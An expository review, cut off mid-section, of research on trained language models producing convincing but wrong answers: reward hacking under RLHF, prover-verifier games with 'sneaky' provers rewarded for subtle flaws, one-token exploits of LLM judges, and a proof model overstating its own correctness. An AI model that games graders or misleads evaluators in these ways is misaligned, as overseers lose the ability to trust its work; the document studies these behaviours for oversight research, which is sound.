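# Evidence that trained AI models produce convincing but wrong arguments

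## Correct answers, convincing answers and how the difference is measured

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Developers usually then train the model further by having it answer questions while a checker decides which answers to accept. The checker may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. This training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers the checker accepts. It would teach the model to answer correctly if the checker never made mistakes, but real checkers do, and a wrong answer that a checker accepts earns the same reward as a right one. Researchers have therefore run experiments to find out how far models learn to produce wrong answers that look right.

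The best-known version of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, a model supplies the ratings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training target then inherits that model's blind spots. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warns that RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is, if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones.

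### Three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three scores that are easily confused. The oracle reward measures what the developer wants, which for a factual question or a program is correctness. Establishing it usually takes experts, often several, working without a time limit, which is too expensive to do for every training example. The human reward is the judgment of an individual evaluator with limited time, who takes shortcuts, overlooks subtle errors and tends to approve of answers that are assertive, wordy or flattering. Even this is too expensive to collect at every step of training, so developers substitute a proxy reward, an automatic score that imitates the human one.

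In the programming half of their study, a program counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark. A student of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to give the human verdict. To build a proxy for these verdicts, Wen and colleagues first watched how such evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the proxy rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. It correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). True correctness correlated less closely with the human verdicts, at 0.49.

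Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues define the gap between the true objective and the proxy as the first minus the second. In their account, a high proxy score at first goes along with real quality, but stronger optimisation moves the model towards kinds of output that the evaluator's training examples barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. A stricter definition, which they take from Joar Skalse's work, requires true performance to fall. That seems too narrow for the present subject, because it excludes a model that becomes more convincing while its accuracy stays the same.

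The term also covers quite different behaviours. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, warns against pooling them into one rate, and the differences between the three rewards support that warning. During training the model receives only the proxy reward, so to mislead people as well, it has to find a trick that also works on human readers it has never encountered. Wen and colleagues consider this harder to achieve, and also more harmful because people can reject bad output when they recognise it. It becomes more likely as the proxy gets better at imitating human judgement, since a close imitation also reproduces the weaknesses of that judgement. Exploiting the weaknesses of a judge, a checker that reads arguments and decides which answer is right, is usually called judge hacking. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro,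 Mester and colleagues (2026) apply the term to AI systems that learn to exploit the prior beliefs and biases of the people supervising them.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a model answers a set of questions and a judge accepts or rejects each answer, while the experimenter holds the gold labels, the trusted correct answers. The approval rate is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. The error rate is the share of all answers that the judge misjudges, either by accepting a wrong one or by rejecting a right one. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

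Suppose that before training, 50 of the 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. After training, the model still gets 50 right and the judge still accepts 40 of those, but it now accepts 30 of the wrong ones. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a case in which the model has improved and the judge tells right answers from wrong ones as well as it did before training.

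| | Before training | After training, more convincing | After training, more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (of which accepted) | 50 (40) | 50 (40) | 75 (60) |
| Wrong answers (of which accepted) | 50 (20) | 50 (30) | 25 (10) |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Error rate | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 60% | 40% |

Approval rises from 60% to 70% in both cases. A developer who watches approval alone cannot tell a model that has learned the subject from one that has learned the judge. The algebra makes the reason plain. Write p for the model's accuracy, t for the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f for the false positive rate. Then

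approval rate = pt + (1 − p)f

error rate = p(1 − t) + (1 − p)f

and the approval rate by itself is one equation in three unknowns. Gold labels supply p, t and f separately.

The false positive rate can rise even if wrong answers have become no more deceptive. One possible cause is a judge who has grown more lenient towards all answers. In the example, t stays at 80%, so leniency doesn't explain the rise, and the judge has become worse at telling right from wrong. Training can also change which questions the model gets wrong. If the model masters the easy ones, its remaining wrong answers come from hard questions, where any judge would struggle, and this alone raises the rate. Wen and colleagues dealt with this second problem by computing the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Their evaluators reported confidence in steps of 25%, and only confidence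 above 50% counted as accepting an answer, so an evaluator who was unsure counted as rejecting it.

A judge's false positive rate also depends on how the wrong solutions it is tested on were found. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a verifier, a model trained to score how likely a solution is to be correct. Their ideal is soundness, a term from the theory of proof systems. A sound verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any model of a given family could produce. No neural network or person can meet that standard, so they settle for a low false positive rate against wrong solutions found with limited adversarial effort. More effort, or a different attacker, could give a different rate for the same verifier.

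### Four kinds of wrong answer that pass

Wrong answers get past checkers for quite different reasons, and evidence about one kind often does duty as evidence about another.

Some wrong answers are honest mistakes that happen to look plausible. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) includes a program that GPT-2, an early language model, wrote for a problem about counting pairs of ordered lists. The program builds tables of factorials, takes remainders in the standard way and ends with a compact formula, but it passes none of the tests. For lists of length one using the numbers 1 and 2, there are three valid pairs, and the program prints 0. GPT-2's training did not involve a checker's approval. The model learned by imitating code that people wrote, so its mistakes look like competent programming.

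Researchers can also train a model to deceive. Kirchner and colleagues trained one model in two roles, a helpful prover rewarded for convincing correct solutions and a sneaky prover rewarded for convincing incorrect ones. Wen and colleagues class such set-ups as intended sophistry, along with models fine-tuned on malicious examples or trained on rewards designed to be exploited. These experiments are good evidence of what a model can do when its trainers aim for deception, but they don't show whether the same behaviour would appear without that aim.

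Unintended sophistry means misleading a checker as a by-product of ordinary training. Wen and colleagues require that the reward, training data and prompts all be innocuous, and that the outputs mislead actual people. They report an experiment that met both conditions, in which evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF than before. Whether it met them is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll blame much of the effect on bugs in the training set-up. In their full account, they show that on questions about stories, the reward model never received the story. They also report that reward hacking disappeared when they reran one of the set-ups with the faults repaired.

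A single wrong answer is rarely enough to tell whether it is an honest mistake or the product of a training reward for misleading, since the text may be the same either way. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the false positive rate on the same questions at different points in training, which is why the bookkeeping in the previous section matters.

The last kind of wrong answer is nonsense that exploits a faulty grader but would fool no person. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as graders often marked an answer correct when it was only a colon or an empty opening such as "Thought process:", with false positive rates as high as 80%. If a model learns to do this in training, it is reward hacking and can ruin the training run, but anyone who reads a few of the answers will notice. A high false positive rate for a model judge is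 therefore evidence of convincing argument only if the experiment also shows what the accepted answers looked like.

### Tasks with known answers

Three collections of questions turn up again and again in these experiments. All of them date from 2021.

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) tests reading comprehension on long texts, mostly science fiction stories, averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Hired writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four possible answers. One question asks what a character called Russell fears most, and the correct answer is being lost and alone. Other people then answered the questions with no time limit, and the majority vote among them and the writer set the gold label, the answer treated as correct. Another group had 45 seconds per question, and the questions most of them got wrong became the hard subset,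 which is half of the 6,737 questions. The labels are good but not perfect. When new readers answered a sample of the questions, their majority vote matched the gold label 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% on the hard questions. Persuasion experiments commonly use only two of the four options, the correct answer and a wrong one.

GSM8K holds about 8,500 school mathematics problems that take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, who get six each. Solutions are easy to grade because a program can compare the final number with the known answer, but flawed reasoning sometimes arrives at the right number, and the program then labels the solution correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, who made the collection, trained verifiers on such labels in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021)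 and used them to pick the best of many candidate solutions. Results improved with up to about 400 candidates, then got worse. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that fool the verifier, which selection from enough candidates can turn up even though nobody trained the model to mislead.

APPS consists of 10,000 programming problems from coding websites, ranging from beginners' exercises to competition level. Researchers grade programs by running them on test cases, with an average of about 21 per problem in the part of the dataset used for evaluation. A few problems have only two test cases. When Hendrycks and colleagues inspected 12 programs that had passed on two tests, they found that 8 were wrong, so a gold label is sometimes only a stricter check and doesn't guarantee that a program is correct.

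These measures are an odd fit for the underlying worry, which concerns work that nobody can reliably check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a body of experiments shows about the safety of a future AI system. On such tasks, human approval does not indicate correctness, and nobody could compute a false positive rate because doing so requires knowing which outputs are wrong.

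Researchers can separate correct answers from convincing ones by using a question whose answer is known and withholding the means of checking it from the judge. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed this idea, called sandwiching, from a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of experts, who take no part until they score the result at the end. Cotra's example was people with no medical training trying to get sound medical advice from a model without consulting a doctor or a textbook. Most of the experiments use gold labels instead of experts.

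Experimenters weaken the judge in different ways, which affects what their results can show. Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, while Wen and colleagues supplied it but allowed only three minutes. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that hiding a text creates only a gap in information, whereas a superhuman system would probably also reason better and know more. They therefore added tasks, including GSM8K, in which the judge has the same information as the advocate but is a weaker model. This is closer to the gap that people worry about, in which the model producing an argument is more capable than the checker reading it. In all of these designs, though, someone with the story or another hour could find the error. Results from experiments with gold labels can therefore only be extrapolated to obfuscated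 arguments, whose flaws neither the judge nor an equally able opponent can feasibly locate.

### Consultancy and debate

Consultancy is one of two recurring ways of presenting arguments to a judge. One model argues for a single answer, and a judge who can ask questions decides whether to believe the model. The experimenter assigns the answer so that it is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a non-expert rates one unreliable expert, although a real RLHF model may well be right more than half the time.

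*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a training method. Two models argue against each other, and a judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

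## Provers trained to write wrong solutions that pass a verifier

If convincing lies are as hard to produce as the debate proposal assumes, a model rewarded for producing them should make little progress. Kirchner and colleagues ran a test of this kind at OpenAI in July 2024, using school mathematics. They trained a helpful prover to write correct solutions and a sneaky prover to write wrong ones, rewarding both for convincing a much smaller verifier. They then retrained the verifier on the provers' solutions and repeated the cycle. The aim was to produce legible solutions, meaning ones whose correctness a checker can easily judge by reading them, and they expected that a verifier trained on clever mistakes would push the helpful prover to write more clearly. The experiment also produced early examples of what a language model writes when it is rewarded for errors that a verifier accepts.

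### The game behind the training

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had proposed the underlying game three years earlier in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. A prover sees a yes-or-no problem and sends the verifier a message. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is true. Their interests therefore match when the true answer is yes and conflict when it is no. Anil and colleagues hoped the verifier would be complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it of a true yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can ever convince it of a false one. Both properties come from the theory of interactive proofs, which studies how a weak checker can get reliable answers from a powerful source it cannot trust.

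The outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information about the answer. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of drowning facts in noise. If the verifier commits first, before either player has seen the problem, the only stable outcomes are complete and sound, because a verifier whose rule has a weakness would do better by switching to a rule without one.

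In one of their two toy experiments, Anil and colleagues used small pictures, each containing a plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier had to name the colour but could examine only part of the picture, and the prover could send it a location to examine. The prover sent the location of the plus when its claim was true and the location of the most misleading patch when its claim was false. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, but the verifier still accepted no false claims. A second verifier, which had trained with a purely cooperative prover, accepted every false claim in the same test. It had learned to accept messages without checking them because its training had never penalised doing so.

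### What the theorem promises

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game from yes-or-no questions to worked solutions. Their verifier gives each solution a score between 0 and 1. Completeness now means that for every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier gives it a 1. Soundness means that the verifier gives a 0 to every incorrect solution from the same model family.

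Their Theorem 1 covers the case where the verifier commits to a scoring rule first and the prover then plays its best response in both the helpful and the sneaky role. In this case, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they belong to an equilibrium, a point at which neither player gains by changing strategy.

The proof needs two conditions on the prover's reward. A solution that fits the assigned role must always get a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the reward must rise with the verifier's score. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which the verifier would give 0.3 to some wrong solution. A perfect verifier has zero loss, and the verifier in an equilibrium must do equally well, so the sneaky prover cannot already be fooling it on that problem. The sneaky prover would therefore get a higher reward by switching to the solution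 that scores 0.3, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

The theorem assumes that a prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem. Language models write partly at random and can represent only some such rules, and training is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium. Even small changes in the assumptions can invalidate this kind of guarantee. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) proves that the guarantee for the original game of Anil and colleagues fails when the players can use a wider range of strategies. For some problems, reaching an equilibrium is then neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system, even though a valid one exists. Evidence that the training method works therefore has to come from experiments.

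### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family for both the prover and the verifier. In the main run, the verifier's initial training on text (pretraining) used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. Some of the problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and ChatGPT generated another 100,000. The prover trained on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half.

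A round starts with the verifier. For each problem it receives past solutions, half of them right and half wrong. In the first round these come from the prover before any of this training, so the wrong ones are ordinary mistakes. In later rounds, solutions from each earlier round's prover replace some of them. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones to the same problem. If it gives two solutions the scores V₁ and V₂, which in practice can be any numbers, the probability it assigns to the first being the better one is

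1 / (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂))

so a lead of one point corresponds to 73%.

The verifier then stays fixed while the prover trains by reinforcement learning. The prover is a single model whose role is set by its prompt. In the sneaky role, it is instructed to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and not to make the flaw obvious. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. The reward also depends on whether the final number is correct.

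The main reward, which Kirchner and colleagues call signed relative convincingness, starts from V′, the verifier's score minus the average score of the batch:

reward = c × h × V′ if V′ is above 0

reward = −1 if V′ is 0 or below

Here c is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, while h is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Suppose the sneaky prover writes a wrong solution that scores 0.6 above the batch average. Since c and h are both −1, the signs cancel and the reward is +0.6. A correct solution with the same score gets −0.6. Any solution that scores at or below the average gets −1, whether or not it is correct.

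Before the next round, both models return to their starting weights, and only the verifier's set of past solutions changes. The next verifier therefore trains on wrong solutions that use a trick that worked in an earlier round, and the prover has to find another.

### Two rewards that worked less well

The main reward breaks one of the theorem's conditions. The sneaky prover loses 0.6 points for a correct, fairly convincing solution but 1 point for a wrong, unconvincing one. Kirchner and colleagues did this deliberately, to put convincingness ahead of playing the assigned role. They compared this reward with one that follows the theorem more closely and one that ignores correctness. The table shows all three rewards for the same four solutions, assuming a batch average of 0.5.

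| Solution by the sneaky prover | Main reward | Correctness-gated reward | Score-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, scores 1.1 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Right, scores 1.1 | −0.6 | −2 | +1.1 |
| Wrong, scores 0.2 | −1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Right, scores 0.2 | −1 | −2 | +0.2 |

The correctness-gated reward equals the verifier's score when the solution's correctness matches the prover's role, and −2 when it doesn't. With this reward, the sneaky prover quickly learned to write wrong solutions but only slowly learned to make them convincing. The verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool, since the sneaky prover needed fewer training steps to succeed in the fourth round than in the second.

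Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles. A verifier could then score well by recognising the helpful prover's style, without learning much about mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small model to predict which role had written a solution. With the main reward, this model could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance throughout the last round. With the correctness-gated reward, the roles stayed easy to distinguish to the end. These results fit the explanation, although they also say that better settings or more rounds might have made this reward work.

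Under the score-only reward, the prover has no assigned role and earns whatever score the verifier gives, as in RLHF. Kirchner and colleagues ran each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. Its accuracy collapsed even though nobody had asked it for wrong answers, because solutions could score higher without the mathematics being right. Over several rounds, the verifiers generally became harder to exploit. When people judged solutions from three of these rounds, their accuracy did not change significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that the solutions became easier for people to check.

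### Solutions that only had to be correct

As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover without a verifier, rewarding it only for reaching the correct final answer. It became the most accurate of their provers. Its solutions grew longer as it worked each problem in several different ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct.

In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements of solutions. They had 45 seconds for each, with no calculator or scratch paper, and were not told whether their judgements were right. They could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the prover had not yet been trained, but they were slower and less accurate on solutions from the correctness-only prover. The decline was steepest on problems that the prover could not reliably solve. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of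 language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary for general readers, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors.

Those errors include rejections of correct but garbled solutions, which the instructions may have encouraged. The experimenters asked contractors to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but labeled solutions by their final number. A contractor who rejected a solution for nonsensical steps would therefore have been marked wrong if its final number was right. The experiment shows that training for correctness alone can make solutions hard to check, but not that the wrong solutions had become more persuasive.

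It is less clear whether current reasoning models have the same problem. These models write out long chains of steps, and their training mostly rewards the final answer. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the start of such a chain and measured how often they went on to solve the problem. Across 12 open models and 84,396 chains, the more accurate models tended to write chains that helped the weaker models less, with a modest correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, tying for third in accuracy and ranking first for helpfulness.

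The comparison covers only problems that all the large models had solved, so it contains no wrong answers that could mislead a weaker model. The models also differ in many ways besides their training reward. Roytburg and colleagues measure how well a chain helps a cooperative reader, while Kirchner and colleagues were interested in how well a reader can catch mistakes.

### From blunders to a single false step

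Early sneaky solutions are poor. In one problem, John sits three exams in three hours. The first takes 45 minutes and the second takes twice as long, so the third takes 45 minutes. A first-round solution converts three hours to 150 minutes, adds 45 and 90 to get 110, then subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. A second-round solution to a problem about how many glasses of lemonade Alex has left discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" and possible pressure from his relatives.

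By the fourth round, some solutions contain only one false step. In one problem, Tom and Jerry split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution adds up the rooms correctly but miscalculates 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25. The correct figure is 2.875, so they need three gallons rather than four, and each should pay $75, not $100. A hurried reader could easily miss this kind of error. Another solution from the same round is less convincing, because it counts 14 days between 1 November and 28 February.

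To measure the trend, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each sneaky solution. The worst portion stayed very bad from round to round, so the solutions still contained a flaw that GPT-4 could detect. The average rating over all portions rose, so the flaws were taking up less of the text. Neither the prompt nor the prover's starting weights can explain the change, since the prover was instructed to include a subtle flaw in every round and its weights were reset to the same starting point each time. The verifier did change between rounds, because it had been trained on the earlier sneaky solutions.

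Human contractors labelled a comparatively high share of these solutions correctly, but that share fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues concluded from this and the helpful prover's results that legibility carries over from small models to people, meaning that errors that are harder for a small verifier to catch are also harder for a person to catch.

The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge is weak, because it comes from a pilot study that the paper itself calls potentially flawed. Ten people had a minute per solution and saw the training rounds in order over about a month. They may have improved with practice, which would have hidden a real increase in difficulty, or become tired and careless, which could explain the whole decline in their accuracy. The main study avoided this problem by mixing the samples and limiting each person to four hours, but it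 included only the helpful prover's solutions, not the sneaky ones. People judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly as training went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those written before training, and many more of them were correct.

### How small the verifier can be

The evidence that the verifier improved is stronger. Because the helpful and sneaky roles share one set of weights, the sneaky prover might have slowed down only because training for the helpful role interfered with it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers only to defeat a given verifier, using each of the three rewards. These attacks took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three attacks, for as long as the attacks ran, in every round after the first. Those with a thousandth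 remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fifth round. Kirchner and colleagues say that three kinds of attack are far from a complete test of soundness.

The method depended on a suitable gap in compute between the prover and the verifier. Training went much the same way when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a verifier at one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. No human reader would accept one solution from that run, to a problem about the age of a girl's father. It repeats a line about defining some useful concepts, starts counting in dollars and gives the answer as 385, when the correct answer is 45.

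At the other extreme, a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round, and the provers became accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, however much it trains, while a verifier that closely resembles the prover makes mistakes the prover can anticipate. They cannot rule out that tuning explains the failures, because they tuned the mix of old and new solutions only for the verifier one thousandth the size of the prover and used the same mix for the others. The small verifier's failure is more troubling for anyone hoping to supervise far more capable systems, though results from one set of school problems don't show where the limit lies in general.

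### The legibility tax

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the prover trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax, a term from their co-author Jan Leike. OpenAI says the method achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness.

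Part of the legibility tax, the accuracy lost when a prover is trained to write clearly, may arise because the prover works out its answer in the same text that has to convince the verifier. Pressure to write clearly can then get in the way of solving the problem. For this reason, Kirchner and colleagues thought their estimate of the tax might be too pessimistic. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and having a second turn its work into something readable.

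Kim and Lee, at the Korean research university KAIST, separate two requirements that Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness combines: that a model solve problems correctly, and that the verifier accept its correct solutions. Their own definition requires only the second, because a model can get some problems wrong and still explain its correct answers in a way that anyone can check. In their decoupled game, a solver is trained for correctness and then kept fixed. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's work into a checkable form and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which also receives the true answer, writes a convincing case for a different one.

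When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator must argue for a wrong answer. In the game that Kim and Lee's theorem covers, it earns more if the verifier believes it, so both translators have an incentive to deceive on those problems. The reward that Kim and Lee used in practice removes this incentive for the faithful translator. If the solver's answer is wrong, a faithful translation that scores above the average loses points for being convincing, although one at or below the average still takes a flat penalty of 2.

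The researchers used two small open models, Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, with 16,000 problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K. Training raised the solver's accuracy on 1,024 test problems from 9.6% to 57.0%. After eight rounds, the faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the combined system scored 56.9%, only 0.1 percentage points below the solver alone. The researchers' own version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%.

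That last comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee's ordinary game differs from the original in its models, prompts, training algorithm and verifier loss, and it ended after four rounds because the sneaky prover had stopped catching up. They also note that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could explain much of the gap.

The larger problem is that they measured accuracy but not legibility. No people judged the translations, and the sample solutions raise doubts about how easy they are to check. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. Before its training, the sneaky translator reaches the right answer, 168, then adds 42 again to get 210 and writes that the verifier will be "absolutely convinced". After eight rounds, it correctly calculates today's figure,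 126, but gives that as the total. This solution is much more convincing, since its arithmetic is correct and only the last step is missing.

But the faithful translator's solution from the same round has the same gap. It also calculates 42 and then 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. Kim and Lee describe this solution as shorter and more direct than the early version, which did show the addition. The two solutions from this round differ mainly in the final number, so a reader can choose between them only by finishing the problem. One example proves little about the rest, but the solver is wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator will faithfully write up nearly all of those wrong answers. The method's value depends on whether readers can spot these errors, which has not been tested.

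### Other forms of the contest

In later work, *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) narrowed the contest to a single step. A "sneaky generator" rewrites a correct step from a mathematical solution as a wrong one, and a critic judges whether the step is correct. The rewritten step counts only if another model solves the problem at least 75% of the time when continuing from the original step and never when continuing from the rewritten one. The winner of each round then gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1.

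The generator and the critic both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Over two rounds of training, the generator got better at deceiving the first critic, and the share of damaging steps that this critic missed rose from 20.6% to 30.3%. But the critic learned faster, and after one round of training on each side it missed only 13.2% of the generator's damaging steps. The contest had become so one-sided that further training on it lowered the critic's average on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, from 76.8% to 72.0%. When Chen and colleagues instead matched the improved generator against the older critic, the resulting critic scored 77.7%.

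In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a checker the same size as the generator stayed ahead of it, whereas an equal-sized checker in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment failed to improve. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Chen and colleagues' critic writes out an analysis before it decides, and it examines one step rather than a whole solution. Their generator also has to introduce an error into a correct step, which leaves it less freedom than a prover that writes the whole solution.

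Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier ask questions. They took programs from APPS, a collection of programming problems, and had GPT-4o-mini insert small bugs, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether each program met its specification. After eight rounds of training, a verifier that could question one or two provers was modestly more accurate, by around 11%, than one working alone. The training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one at least part of the time, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn that this skill could carry over to manipulating people.

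*Trust but Verify* (2026) runs the exchange without such training. It keeps the weights of both the prover and the verifier fixed, and uses the verifier's rejections to prompt new attempts. The paper claims no formal soundness for the method, since the prover may still defend a wrong answer persuasively and the verifier may miss a valid objection.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained the most capable system of this family, a model that writes full mathematical proofs, using another model's grade as the reward. The system has no sneaky role. The first grader was trained on experts' marks, so it could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right low mark even if it invented the flaws it cited. Shao and colleagues added a second grader to check whether the reported flaws were real, and the average quality of the criticisms, as measured by that second grader,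 rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

As the proofs improved, the grader began to miss errors when it read a proof only once. Shao and colleagues then had it check each new proof many times and added the errors it found to its training data. In the last two rounds, this process entirely replaced human labelling. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked the system's highest-scoring proofs, so the result does not depend on the grader's own marks. The result does not measure how often the grader would accept a wrong proof.

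During development, Shao and colleagues asked the proof-writing model to assess its own proofs as it wrote them. Although no one had trained it to deceive, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the separate grader could easily find the flaws. The researchers changed the reward so that about a quarter of it depended on accurate self-assessment, and the model earned more by admitting an error than by hiding it.

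## How training on human approval made wrong answers harder to spot

DeepSeek's proof-writing model overrated its own work although nobody had trained it to deceive. In September 2024, Wen and colleagues had looked for a similar by-product of training in answers written for people. They had evaluators judge answers a model gave before and after RLHF, which took about 150 hours of human work, and compared the verdicts with gold labels. They described the result as unintended sophistry.

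### Two small models and three rewards

Both models were small even for 2024, with seven billion parameters each, the numbers that training adjusts. For questions about the QuALITY stories, Wen and colleagues first trained Meta's Llama-2-7B to imitate 531 answers with supporting arguments. The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. For the APPS programming problems, they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B to imitate the benchmark's solutions to 2,148 problems.

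The researchers then used reinforcement learning, running it twice on the stories with different reward models. The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human judgements of arguments about the stories, some written by people and some by GPT-4. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two models and pick the better one. Companies use such comparisons to train, rank and advertise their models, so this set-up seemed closest to common practice.

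In the programming set-up, the reward came directly from tests, without a reward model. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, meaning the two that the most programs from the starting model already passed. This stood in for human checking because a pilot study had shown that the evaluators mostly tried a few easy inputs. The training itself used no human verdicts, so it counts as RLHF only in a loose sense.

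### The people who judged the answers

For the stories, Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers through Upwork and kept the 35 who did well enough on ten practice items. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Each saw the question, both options, the model's answer and argument, and the story, and had three minutes to decide. A story of average length takes about 15 minutes to read, so they could search for a relevant passage but not read the whole story.

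To evaluate the programs, Wen and colleagues hired 20 students, mostly in computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. They dropped those whose verdicts looked like ChatGPT's or who wrote tests in the wrong format. The rest had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They were probably more careful than the anonymous visitors who supply much of the feedback that companies use.

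A correct verdict on a story paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. Payment for programs also depended on the evaluator's stated confidence:

| Verdict on a program | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A student with no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 on average from a fully confident guess but only $2 from saying they were unsure. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage unsure answers, and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities. Because an unsure verdict counted as a rejection, encouraging students to guess may have raised the false positive rate, but the same payment scheme applied to programs from before and after training.

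The evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions for each task. They did not know which version of the model had produced each output, and nobody saw the same question twice. Wen and colleagues chose 200 of the questions so that both versions were right on half and both were wrong on the other half. The false positive rates are therefore based on about 100 questions per set-up. For the other measures, the researchers reweighted the verdicts to represent the full range of questions.

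### More approval without more accuracy

Approval and errors rose together in all three set-ups.
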